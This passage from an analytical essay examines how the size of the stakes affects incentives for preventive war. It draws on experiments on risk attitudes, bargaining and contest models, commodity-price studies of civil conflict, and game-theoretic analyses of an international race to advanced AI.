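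More recent data in *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (2023) suggest that people become slightly more willing to take risks as their total wealth rises. Lasting increases in income led investors to hold a larger share of their portfolios in stocks, which outweighed a small shift away from stocks after their investments did well. If governments behaved the same way, economic growth would make them slightly more willing to take risks.

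The evidence fits the theory fairly well. People become more cautious when a prize grows and their other wealth doesn't, but their attitude to proportional risks stays about the same when their whole fortune changes. However, neither kind of study covers anything close to a thousandfold increase in wealth, and extending the results that far can give absurd answers. The utility function that Holt and Laury fitted to their data has a relative risk aversion of about 0.3 at $2 and 1.2 at $180. At $1 million it would be over 500, and a person with that utility would pay more than $8,000 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000.

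It is also unclear whether attitudes to risk change with the stakes because the value of money changes. Gneezy and colleagues gave other Kenyan students, chosen at random, a second problem in which both options were risky. Expected utility theory predicts the same proportion of safe choices in both groups. The gap between the two proportions grew from 9.8 to 24.1 percentage points when the stakes rose, so no utility function can explain the whole change. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, also found that attitudes to risk varied systematically with the stakes, which they attribute to imprecision in how people process the amounts.

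*Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) studied 153 students in Beijing, with prizes of up to more than a month's income. Relative risk aversion rose with the stakes, entirely because about 73 percent of the students became less optimistic about their chances of winning when the prizes were larger. The way students valued amounts of money did not change. The other students nearly maximized their average winnings at every scale.

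The same students also faced each lottery as possible losses from a sum they had already received. In this version, higher stakes did not make them consistently more cautious. The leaders of a declining state are likely to see their situation in terms of losses too, since they compare a war with the gradual loss of their current position. They may therefore not show the caution that people show over large gains.

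## When a larger prize favours the winner more than proportionally

In Powell's model, the winner of a war takes everything that survives, however large the total. Real winners usually take less, and their share may depend on the size of the total. A prize is convex if doubling the total more than doubles the advantage of winning over sharing. Suppose two states could share $100 billion equally, but the winner of a war would get 60 percent, so winning is worth $10 billion more than sharing. If the total doubles and the winner would still get 60 percent, the advantage doubles to $20 billion. If the winner would get 70 percent of the larger total, the advantage rises to $40 billion, and the prize is convex.

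Call the winner's part of whatever survives a war the captured share, s(V), and suppose the loser keeps the rest. For very patient states, Powell's condition for war then becomes

Δ(1 − d)[2s(V) − 1] > d.

The square bracket is the difference between the winner's share and the loser's. If the winner takes everything, the bracket is 1 and the condition is the same as Powell's. If the winner and the loser would each get half, the bracket is 0 and neither side has a reason to fight. V drops out of the condition only if the share the winner captures is the same at every V.

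The table shows average payoffs per period to a very patient declining state when p is 0.3, Δ is 0.3 and d is 0.1.

| Total (V) | Captured share | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 48.6 | 53.2 | Wait |
| 200 | 60% | 97.2 | 106.4 | Wait |
| 200 | 90% | 118.8 | 95.6 | Fight |

As the share the winner captures rises from 60 to 100 percent, the shift in power needed for war falls from 0.56 to 0.11. It can't fall further, because 0.11 is the threshold in Powell's original model, where the winner already takes everything. So a rising share makes war more likely only where the winner would otherwise have taken less than everything.

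### Leads that widen

One reason the winner's share can rise is that an early lead can grow. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) describe war's rewards as compounding when doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow. A state that settles gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

Ordinary growth doesn't widen a lead in this way, because two economies that both grow by 3 percent a year keep the same shares of their combined output. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from the research organization Forethought, considers what would happen if growth rates rose with the size of the economy. This might happen once machines could do all kinds of work, because a country could then invest its output in more labor, which would produce more output. The essay notes that most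 economists don't expect growth to accelerate significantly.

Suppose the winner of a war starts with 60 percent of the surviving economy and the loser with 40 percent, and each side's growth rate is proportional to its size. The last column gives the shift in power that would make a very patient state fight if a war destroyed a tenth of everything and the winner ended up with the share shown.

| Total after growth | Winner's share | Shift needed for war |
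|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 180 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 700 | 86% | 0.16 |
| 6,118 | 98% | 0.12 |

In these figures, the total is the same in war and peace, which leaves out trade. Two states that trade freely may grow more like a single economy. By the time the separate economies totalled 180, a combined economy with the same growth rule would have reached 600. Half of that is 300, compared with 120 for the winner of the war. Forethought similarly argues that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, because the others could trade among themselves.

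According to the essay, a more convincing objection is that countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort, and the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. If it didn't try, or failed, the share the leader captures might stay close to where it started.

A country could also pull ahead like this without fighting anyone. Its growth would then shift power away from its rivals much faster than the ordinary differences in growth that Powell thought too slow to cause preventive war.

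### When the whole is worth more than its parts

A winner may gain more than the two sides would have had in total if they had divided the prize. *Bargaining Versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) studies contests over something that both sides use in production, such as land. With increasing returns, doubling the land more than doubles the output. Skaperdas suggests that whole plains and valleys were worth more under one state because a single state could build unified irrigation and transport. Each side may then prefer a chance of winning all the land to a guaranteed share of it.

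With increasing returns, output grows more than proportionally with land, but having more land at stake doesn't necessarily change the choice between fighting and splitting it. Suppose output is the square of the land. Ten units produce 100 under one owner and 50 if two owners split them equally. Twenty units produce 400 under one owner and 200 if split. Now suppose a war has even odds, destroys a fifth of the output and gives the winner all the land. With ten units, war is worth 40 to each side on average, compared with 25 from splitting the land. With twenty, it is worth 160, compared with 100. Doubling the land quadruples every payoff, so each side still does better by fighting.

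The choice changes if returns become stronger as the total grows. Let x units of land produce x + x²/100.

| Land | Output under one owner | Output of each half | Average value of war to each side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 5.25 | 4.4 | Split |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 3,000 | 4,400 | Fight |

If we measure the captured share against what the two halves would produce, it rises from about 1.05 to 1.83. With even odds and nothing for the loser, each side prefers war to an equal split when

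s(V)(1 − d) > 1.

This condition can hold even if power doesn't shift. But the two sides could also run the larger territory together and divide the harvest, which would give each of them 5,500. Each would have to trust the other with a shared irrigation system, so the obstacle is again a commitment problem.

### A prize large enough to buy safety

Some prizes may be worth far more above a certain size because they give the winner lasting security. Forethought gives the example of the sun's energy, of which less than a billionth reaches the earth. A leading country that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and others would catch up. If it had claimed most of the solar system's resources by then, its lead could become permanent. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim about 60 percent of these resources or more than 99 percent.

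With a threshold like this, the captured share jumps. Suppose that when the total is below 500 a year, a defeated state always recovers eventually, so the winner averages only 60 percent of what survives. From 500 upward, the winner can afford a position that nobody can reverse, and it keeps everything. The condition for war is

0.2Δ(1 − d) > d

below the threshold and Δ(1 − d) > d above it. If Δ is 0.3 and d is 0.1, the declining state waits when the total is 499 and fights when it is 501. Growth that doesn't cross the threshold has no effect.

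If the total grows enough, half of it may also be enough to make a state safe. Suppose a state needs at least 100 units to be safe, and being safe doubles the value of what it has. Two equally strong states can either split the total evenly or fight a war that destroys a fifth of it and leaves the loser with nothing.

| Total | Worth of half | Average worth of war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
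| 100 | 50 | 40 | Split |
| 150 | 75 | 120 | Fight |
| 250 | 250 | 200 | Split |

War is the better choice only when the total is between 125 and 200, because in that range the winner would have enough to make itself safe but two equal partners would not. Growth past 125 therefore creates a reason to fight, and growth past 200 removes it, as long as both states can secure their halves before power shifts.

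This assumes that a fixed amount of wealth is enough to make a state safe, as it would be with the purely defensive systems Drexler has in mind. If a state is safe only when it is much richer than its rival, half the total is never enough, and war stays attractive however large the total becomes.

Even when victory brings lasting security, the size of the prize doesn't always affect the decision to fight. In Skaperdas's model of war and armed peace, victory again ends the need for arms. Both sides arm in proportion to the value of what they contest, and war destroys a fixed fraction of it, so the value cancels out of the comparison between war and peace. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the two sides fight whenever their discount factor is above one third, whatever the prize is worth.

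### Leaders who prefer the gamble

Even if the winner's share never changes, a leader may value a very large gain more than proportionally. Economists describe this with a convex utility function, in which each additional unit of wealth adds more utility than the last. A leader with such a function is risk-acceptant, meaning they prefer some gambles to receiving the gambles' average value for certain.

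Suppose a leader can have half of the total for certain or fight with a chance q of winning. If losing leaves nothing, and nothing has a utility of 0, the leader fights when

q·u((1 − d)s(V)V) > u(V/2).

The table gives the chance of winning that a leader would need if war destroyed a fifth of the total and the winner took the rest.

| Total (V) | Utility x | Utility x² | Utility x + x²/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
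| 1 | 62.5% | 39% | 62% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 39% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 62.5% | 39% | 39% |

The leader in the third column is much keener to fight than the one in the second, but that keenness doesn't depend on the size of the total. This leader's utility is the square of wealth, which has a constant relative risk aversion of −1, so V cancels as it did for cautious leaders with constant relative risk aversion. Growth makes war more tempting only for the leader in the last column, who becomes more risk-acceptant as the total grows.

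The same distinction applies to a leader who cares only about having complete control. No division will satisfy this leader, whether the world is poor or rich.

Skaperdas shows that a settlement is still possible when only one side is risk-acceptant. If the total is 100, the odds are even and war costs nothing, a leader whose utility is the square of wealth values war as much as a certain 71. Two such leaders would need 142 between them, so no division can satisfy both. But if the second leader's utility is the square root of wealth, that leader values war at only 25, and both would prefer a split of 72 for the first and 28 for the second to war.

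Powell notes that even two risk-acceptant states would do better to draw lots than to fight, if the loser could be held to the result.

Skaperdas knows of no evidence that leaders who decide on war are less averse to risk than other people, and he doubts that a taste for risk is an important cause of conflict. The experiments with large prizes also give little support to a taste for risk as a source of convexity, since most people became more cautious as the possible gains grew.

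### Wealth that is hard to take

The captured share may also fall as states become richer. An army can occupy an oil field more easily than it can take over people's skills. Suppose the winner gets a fixed amount F of whatever wealth armies can seize, and the two sides keep equal parts of everything else. Before any destruction, the captured share is

s(V) = 1/2 + F/(2V),

and the condition for war becomes

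Δ(1 − d)F/V > d.

Let F be 100, Δ be 0.3 and d be 0.1. If armies can seize everything, so that V is also 100, the declining state gains 27 per period by fighting at today's odds, and the war destroys 10. If V grows to 300 while F stays at 100, the gain is still 27 but the war destroys 30. The state no longer wants to fight once V exceeds 270.

This result depends on the war damaging wealth that nobody can capture. If the fighting destroyed a tenth of the oil field's value and nothing else, the comparison would remain 27 against 10, and growth elsewhere would not prevent the war.

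Conquered wealth can also be worth less to the winner than it was to its previous owners. Skaperdas explains that, with diminishing returns, a winner that takes all the land has more than it can use well, while the loser has too little. The same happens when land is most useful combined with other things that the two sides own separately. He expects these effects to favour settlement in rich modern economies, but notes that high-income countries fought enormous wars in the first half of the twentieth century.

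### When growth ends cooperation

A larger total can undermine cooperation even if the share each side can grab stays the same. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) shows how this could happen in organizations, politics and markets. Its model includes neither war nor the kind of power shift that leads to preventive war.

Two partners own shares of a pie. In every period, each partner chooses whether to expand the pie or grab a larger share of it. Expanding permanently adds a fixed amount, ω. Grabbing takes a fixed share of the pie, κ, from the other partner. If both grab, their efforts cancel out. At the end of each period, each partner receives their share of the pie.

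Suppose the partners start with equal shares, an expansion adds 10, and a grab moves a sixteenth of the pie. The table shows what one partner receives in the next period.

| Current pie | Both expand | This partner grabs, the other expands | Both grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 22.5 |
| 65 | 42.5 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| 85 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 42.5 |

When the pie is 45 or 65, expanding it is better even for someone who thinks only one period ahead. At 85, grabbing is better, so both partners grab and the pie stays at 85 forever, although both would be better off if they kept expanding it.

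In general, a partner with a share h gains more in the next period from grabbing than from expanding when

π > (ω/κ)h − ω,

where π is the size of the pie. In the example, this means a pie above 70 for a partner with half, above 30 for a partner with a quarter, and above 110 for one with three quarters. The partner with the smaller share therefore stops cooperating first. The larger partner goes on expanding the pie for a while and loses part of its share in the process.

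Once the pie is large enough, cooperation has to stop, however patient the partners are. Threatening to stop cooperating won't prevent a grab, because a partner who grabs once can defend the larger share from then on. If the pie is 10,000, a successful grab gains 625 in every period, while two expansions add only 20 to the whole pie.

Both partners can foresee this. Just before the pie reaches that size, neither can reward the other with future cooperation, so each chooses the action with the higher immediate payoff. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the smallest pie at which grabbing has the higher immediate payoff. The limit in the example is therefore 70 at every discount factor.

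Delgado-Vega and Lee find signs of this pattern in several cases. In 1961, new resources from the Kennedy administration set off a serious conflict within the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, an American civil rights organization. Between 1914 and 1940, cigarette advertising mostly expanded the whole market, but by the 1960s companies were trying to take each other's customers. These cases could have other explanations. For example, an organization that grows may also attract members who disagree more.

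A grab always transfers the same share of the pie, so the prize in this model is not convex. The size of the pie still matters because the reward for cooperating, ω, is fixed, while the reward for grabbing grows with the pie. If ω grew in proportion to the pie, a pie a thousand times larger would not change the choice between cooperating and grabbing.

Suppose each expansion instead adds a fraction g of the current pie. Expanding then has the higher immediate payoff when

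hg > κ(1 + g),

and the size of the pie has disappeared. With equal shares and a grab of one sixteenth, this holds at every size if g is above about 14 percent. Delgado-Vega and Lee find that growth still stops if the percentage is small enough, but that the partners may be able to continue forever if it is larger. They defend the fixed amount by citing research that questions whether exponential growth is realistic. The model's pessimism therefore applies to a future in which cooperation adds a steady amount each year, and much less to one in which it adds a steady percentage.

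Cooperation may fail even if a share of a larger pie is harder to grab. If the share that a grab transfers falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the pie's size, growth still stops, because the amount transferred rises without limit. The share has to fall faster for cooperation to last, as in the earlier example where armies can seize only a fixed amount of wealth.

Delgado-Vega and Lee also let conflict destroy part of the pie. Whenever both partners grab, the pie shrinks by a fraction d. They show that cooperation still can't expand the pie without limit if

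d < κ(1 − δ)/(δ + (1 − δ)κ),

though periods of growth and decline may alternate. With a grab of one sixteenth, this covers destruction of up to about 6 percent per period when the discount factor is 0.5, but only about 0.7 percent when it is 0.9. If conflict is much more destructive than that, sufficiently patient partners may be able to keep the pie growing, because each can threaten the other with a long and ruinous fight. Patience, which made no difference when conflict destroyed nothing, now helps them cooperate.

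## What income and conflict data show

*Civil War* (Blattman and Miguel, 2009) reports that civil wars are several times as common in the poorest countries as in the richest quarter. This correlation doesn't establish that a much richer world would be more peaceful, because war also makes countries poor, and poverty has two opposite effects on the incentive to fight. People in a poor country give up little income by joining a rebellion, but they also have less to win. Economists who tried to explain the pattern found the same cancellation that appears in Powell's model.

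### A contest over a prize

The standard economic model of civil war is a contest in which two sides buy arms to win a prize worth V. In the simplest version, which Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use for most of their analysis, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on arms. If one side spends g₁ and the other g₂, the first can expect

V g₁/(g₁ + g₂) − g₁.

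It does best to keep buying until one more dollar of arms adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V g₂/(g₁ + g₂)² = 1.

The other side faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount, g. The condition becomes V/(4g) = 1, so each side spends V/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if neither had spent anything.

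If the value of the prize, V, doubles, both sides spend twice as much and together still waste half of V. The wasted share can differ in other versions of the contest, but it doesn't depend on V. For example, if geography gives one side an 80 percent chance of winning when both spend equally, each spends 0.16V and together they waste 32 percent of the prize.

Suppose a country has a million workers, the government collects a tenth of their wages, and two sides hire soldiers at the going wage to fight over that revenue. In a country ten times richer, the two sides would spend ten times as much on the fight, but each soldier would also cost ten times as much, so they would hire the same number of soldiers.

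| Yearly wage | Revenue to fight over | Spending by each side | Soldiers on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 million | $25 million | 25,000 |
| $10,000 | $1 billion | $250 million | 25,000 |
| $1,000 | $200 million | $50 million | 50,000 |
| $500 | $100 million | $25 million | 50,000 |

The first two rows show why economists call such a model income-neutral. The cost of diverting people to fighting and the reward for it rise together, so the same number of people fight in the poor country as in the rich one. In the third row, the government has another $100 million in revenue, perhaps from oil, and wages are unchanged. In the fourth, wages have halved and revenue is unchanged. Either change doubles the number of soldiers.

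Blattman and Miguel report Fearon's 2007 argument that higher incomes may have no net effect on the amount of fighting in civil wars if a state's revenue comes entirely from taxes on its citizens' incomes and nobody is averse to risk. They add that there may be a net effect if the value of extra wealth changes as people get richer, or if revenue does not rise in proportion to income.

One weakness of the contest model is that it never predicts peace, because it treats buying arms and fighting as the same act. *The Incidence of Civil War* (Besley and Persson, 2008) lets the opposition decide whether to rebel. The opposition rebels when the revenue left after paying for public services exceeds a threshold proportional to the wage. Multiplying wages and revenue by the same number therefore doesn't change whether there is a war or how many soldiers each side raises.

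The threshold also depends on the captured share, which a constitution can limit by making the winner share revenue with the loser. Suppose government and rebel soldiers fight equally well, and the opposition would have an even chance of gaining power peacefully. If the law gives the losing group a quarter of the money the government hands out, it takes twice as much revenue to start a war as when the winner can keep everything. If the law requires an equal split, no amount of revenue is enough to start one.

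### Poor countries and bad years

Researchers have found that civil wars are more common in poor countries and tend to follow a fall in income. Many had explained both patterns by arguing that people who earn little give up little income by fighting. In *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) showed that this argument explains why wars follow a fall in income but not why they are more common in poor countries.

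In a simplified example, two groups earn equal incomes. If one attacks by surprise, the country loses half of that year's output because people are fighting instead of working. The attacker has a 52 percent chance of winning, and the winner takes all output from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later years together are worth nine times the first.

| Each group's income this year | Its income in each later year | Loss this year from attacking | Gain in later years | Better choice |
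|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.036 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.36 | Attack |
| 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | Attack |

The country in the second row is permanently poor. Fighting costs it a tenth as much as it costs the country in the first row, but victory is also worth a tenth as much, so it stays at peace. In the third row, income has halved for one year. Fighting costs less this year, but the winner will still own a normal economy afterward. No payment between the groups can prevent this war, because each can expect 9.62 from attacking first, which adds up to 19.24, and the whole economy is worth only 19.

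In each of the last two rows, the future is twice as rich as the present, so they describe the same problem at different scales. A slump that people expect to end has the same effect on the choice to fight as a forecast of growth. Wars that follow slumps are therefore indirect evidence for the earlier result that a future growing faster than the present can make fighting more attractive.

Blattman and Miguel, by contrast, say that Chassang and Padró i Miquel's work predicts that expected growth makes war less likely today. In the simple calculation above, a slump can cause an attack only if the later years favor attacking, and a boom in those years then makes attacking more tempting. The full theory might give a different result because it also includes fear. In *Mutual fear and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008), each side may attack because it thinks the other is about to, and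 bad economic conditions make that fear more reasonable.

Slumps could also lead to war for reasons that have little to do with the cost of fighting. Blattman and Miguel describe a model by Ernesto Dal Bó and Robert Powell in which only the government knows how much money it has. In a bad year, the government can offer its opponents little, and they may fight because they suspect it of hiding money.

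### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Researchers can use world commodity prices to separate the effects of what people lose by fighting from the effects of what they could gain, because a price change can affect one much more than the other. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a higher coffee price raises the wages that people would give up to fight. Pumping oil takes few workers, so a higher oil price does little for wages but increases the money that armed groups can steal.

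Dube and Vargas (2009), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used this difference to study the war in Colombia between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. Using records of attacks, clashes and casualties in more than 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, they looked at what happened when the world price of coffee or oil changed. They compared the change in violence in municipalities that produced a lot of that commodity with the change elsewhere. Fighting in one Colombian town is unlikely to move a world price, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect.

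The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. According to the final version of the study, published in 2013, the fall led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks and 14 percent more casualties in the average coffee-growing municipality, compared with places that grew none. Wages and working hours fell more in the coffee areas. Armed groups recruited mostly from rural workers, and some paid regular salaries.

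The price of oil rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality rose by an extra 14 percent. Local governments in these municipalities received more oil money, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased. Paramilitaries took a share by drilling many holes in the country's main pipeline to steal oil. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets.

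The same pattern held for other exports. Violence fell when prices rose for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco, and it rose with the prices of coal and gold. Dube and Vargas also checked whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, because that could also have increased violence. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in the coffee areas.

The oil result can be reconciled with the earlier argument that a temporary rise in current income should favor peace. That argument assumed that the extra income could buy off a rival and that a war would destroy part of it. In Colombia, armed groups could take oil money without first winning a war, so a good year gave them more reason to use violence that same year. The effect of new income on conflict depends on whether people can earn it only in peacetime or can also get it by force.

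Comparisons between municipalities also may not distinguish new violence from violence that has moved. If an armed group moved its fighters from a cattle district to an oil town, violence would fall in the district and rise in the town. The estimates would show an increase in the oil town even if the country as a whole was no more violent.

### Evidence from many countries

Colombia could be a special case, and studies elsewhere had reached conflicting conclusions. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) collects 46 studies that used changes in world prices in a similar way, and puts 88 estimates from 37 of them on a common scale. The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how much prices and conflict usually vary. The first column averages the studies' estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The second allows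 the true effect to differ between studies.

| Commodity | Average effect of a price rise | Effect allowing for differences between studies | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | −0.021 | −0.009 | 45 |
| Oil and gas | 0.010 | 0.010 | 13 |
| Small-scale mining | 0.004 | 0.004 | 16 |
| Commercial mining | 0.000 | 0.003 | 4 |
| Several types together | 0.004 | 0.006 | 10 |

Higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it, as in Colombia. The estimated effects look small, partly because violence in any one place varies for many other reasons. For coffee areas in Peru and Colombia, the agricultural estimate implies that a 190 percent price rise in the 1990s reduced attacks by 55 percent. The agricultural result is less certain than the oil result because the smaller figure in the second column is not statistically significant.

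Some of the exceptions fit the theory. In one of the studies, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations, which need fewer workers than small farms. Small-scale gold and diamond mining employs many people, so higher prices should discourage fighting, but they seem to have slightly increased it. Rebels can easily carry off diamonds and gold dust, and this apparently mattered more than the jobs.

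Blair and colleagues found no effect of price changes on conflict when they averaged across all types of commodity. This mostly reflects a mixture of price changes that reduced conflict and others that increased it, rather than the cancellation in the contest model. A proper test of income neutrality would need wages and the prize to rise together.

Most of these studies counted small conflicts along with large ones. The evidence on full-scale civil wars long looked weaker. Bazzi and Blattman's *Economic Shocks and Conflict* found no clear effect of price shocks on whether conflicts started, and only weak evidence that higher prices led to fewer deaths in battle. But Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone had found in 2010 that falling export prices made civil war more likely in sub-Saharan Africa.

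Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traced much of the disagreement to how researchers weight export prices. To measure how a change in world prices affects a country, they average the prices of its exports, giving more weight to the goods it exports most. Bazzi and Blattman updated these weights over time. But unrest can disrupt farming and trade before a war begins, so the updated weights may partly reflect the approach of war. Ciccone used the same data, for 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, but kept the weights fixed.

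With fixed weights, a fairly typical rise in farm prices, about 20 percent over three years, lowered the chance of a civil war starting to about 30 percent below its usual level. In sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, the reduction was about 60 percent. With the updated weights, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Results also varied when Ciccone used only each country's main agricultural export, and the effect over the whole period since 1957 was not significant.

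Besley and Persson found that civil war became more common when a country's export prices rose, which they attribute to the larger revenue available to whoever governs. It also became more common when import prices rose, which in their model lowers wages. Neither effect appeared where political institutions were strong. This supports the idea that a larger prize raises the risk of war mainly when the winner can keep most of it.

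### Two centuries of growth

Commodity studies compare good years with bad ones. To test whether the overall scale of wealth matters, we would want data on economies that grew many times larger. *Vote or Fight?* (Levine, Martinelli and Stoelinga, 2021) comes closest, with data going back to 1815. It counts attempts to overthrow a government by force, including coups, but leaves out regional civil wars.

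World income per person has grown more than tenfold since 1815, but Levine and his co-authors find that such attempts have not become less common and, if anything, have become more common. At any one time, however, countries with incomes close to those of the richest have far fewer such attempts. Absolute income has little effect once a country's income relative to the richest is taken into account.

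Their model explains this with the destroyed fraction. The prize and the cost of raising soldiers are both proportional to income, so they cancel out, but fighting also damages the economy. They estimate that every $100 spent on soldiers causes about $2,000 of damage. They compare a leading economy to a finely tuned engine, which a handful of sand would ruin, while an engine already full of sand would lose much less.

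Suppose the most productive country needs one hour to make something that takes a poorer country five, and a war adds an hour in both. Output falls by half in the leading country but by only a sixth in the poorer one. Under Powell's condition for very patient states, destroying half of output is enough to rule out preventive war. If war destroys only a sixth, a power shift of just over 0.2 would cause one. If the whole world becomes more productive and the poorer country stays equally far behind, the model predicts no change.

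This is the best support in the data for the view that scale cancels out of the calculation but destructiveness does not, though it isn't proof. High-income countries also tend to have stronger courts, legislatures and police, any of which could prevent violence. Levine and colleagues measure productivity before the fighting starts, so war can't have caused the low income they observe, but something earlier could have caused both. They also assume that the two parties can't share power and that they think only about the current period, so the model leaves out fear of a rival's future strength.

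### From civil wars to preventive wars

Very little of this research examines preventive motives. Blattman and Miguel complained in 2009 that economists had often tested simple contest models but barely studied commitment problems, even though these were among the leading explanations for civil war.

Some of the wars in the data may nonetheless be preventive. Blattman and Miguel describe strong rebels who fight a temporarily weak government before economic recovery, foreign aid or export earnings restore its strength. A slump would then cause war partly by weakening the government relative to the rebels for a time, and partly by making recruits cheap.

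Windfalls can also change the balance of power. Adhvaryu, Fenske and colleagues (2018), in *Resources, Conflict, and Economic Development in Africa*, model resources as increasing both what a group can lose and its strength in a fight, and conclude that the risk of conflict depends on how much each side has as well as on the total. A study that records only the price of oil can't separate the effect of a larger prize from the effect of a shift in power, which seriously limits its use in predicting preventive wars.

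There is much less evidence on wars between states. Blair and colleagues mention a smaller group of studies on interstate disputes but do not include them. The wage effect probably matters less in such wars, because governments can conscript soldiers and spend much of their military budgets on equipment. The most relevant finding for preventive war is still the link between interest rates and major-power wars in *Preventive war and sovereign debt*, but that link doesn't show whether a larger future income would make war more or less likely. Rich countries can also be peaceful at home and still fight each other, as they did in the two world wars.

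## What analyses of war over advanced AI assume

Analysts of war over advanced AI usually agree that the stakes are enormous, but they seldom explain how the size of the stakes affects the decision to attack. The earlier calculations suggest asking of each analysis whether the damage from a conflict grows with the value of AI, whether the winner's share grows too, whether today's wealth counts separately from the wealth that AI might bring, and what the losing side keeps.

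### A framework built on the power shift

Burdette and Demelash, whose work the research organization RAND published, identify four factors that affect how likely a preventive attack is. Clark (2025) quotes them in the newsletter *Import AI 430* from the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Leaders consider how power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival would come anyway, perhaps through extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

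The value at stake, V, enters this list indirectly, through the power shift. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change is rapid and the first country's lead lasts. Explosive growth could make everyone richer and could also let one country outgrow another. If every pie grows by the same factor, only the change in relative power gives a state a new reason to attack.

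They describe preventive attacks as likely when force seems "cost-effective", but don't specify whether the cost grows with the value of AI. In their most dangerous case, the leaders of a declining state believe that a stronger rival will destroy them, and that a limited attack could prevent this without causing a general war that would destroy them too. Peace and general war are both worth about nothing to that state, however rich the world is, so its decision depends on whether the attack can work and stay limited.

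Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason is that a country with a monopoly could use its AI to attack more effectively or with fewer losses, which would be an advantage at any V.

Other analysts disagree about how much the winner would gain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the advantage depends on the gap in capabilities, so reaching superintelligence a week early would not be decisive by itself. But a small lead could widen quickly once AI automates AI research. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that first-mover advantages on the battlefield would be smaller, because rival armies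 would adapt.

In these arguments, the share of the total value that the winner captures depends on how fast its lead widens and how long it lasts. If a very valuable technology spreads quickly, the winner could end up with a modest share. The winner's prize grows more than proportionally with the total only if the growth that enlarges the total also widens the lead.

### What happens when the benefits are multiplied

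Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give explicit payoffs in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose steady or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A country that develops steadily while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the dangers of rushing, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

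Accelerating against a steady rival is worthwhile when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is smaller than the gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If c is larger, neither has a reason to accelerate as long as it trusts the other not to. In the table, x is 0.3.

| First country gets (A) | Second country gets (B) | Cost of rushing (c) | Each gets if both are steady | One gets by accelerating alone | Is restraint stable? |
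|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 15 | 70 | 67 | Yes |
| 200 | 80 | 15 | 140 | 149 | No |
| 200 | 80 | 30 | 140 | 134 | Yes |
| 200 | 140 | 15 | 170 | 167 | Yes |

Doubling the benefits starts a race if the danger stays the same, but not if the danger doubles too. In the last row, both countries get 100 more than in the first row, so the gap between winning and losing is still 60 and restraint is still stable.

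Abraham and colleagues assume that c doesn't depend on the rewards, and they list this among the model's limitations. The assumption makes a big difference. Suppose that instead of c, accelerating brings a probability q of losing everything. With the payoffs in the first row, accelerating alone is worth 82(1 − q), compared with 70 from restraint. A country accelerates if q is below about 15 percent, and multiplying A and B by a thousand doesn't change that threshold.

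Their second model adds what countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives, so the present counts separately. Suppose each country keeps the same strategy until then. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round, and m the extra amount a country earns in each earlier round by developing steadily while its rival does the same. Restraint is stable when

[a/(1 − a)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < m.

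In the next table, a is 20 percent, A starts at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.3. In the second row, A, B and c are ten times as large, but m is unchanged.

| AGI payoffs and danger | c starts at 10, m = 1 | c starts at 15, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | Restraint is stable | Both accelerate |
| Ten times as large | Both accelerate | Restraint is stable |

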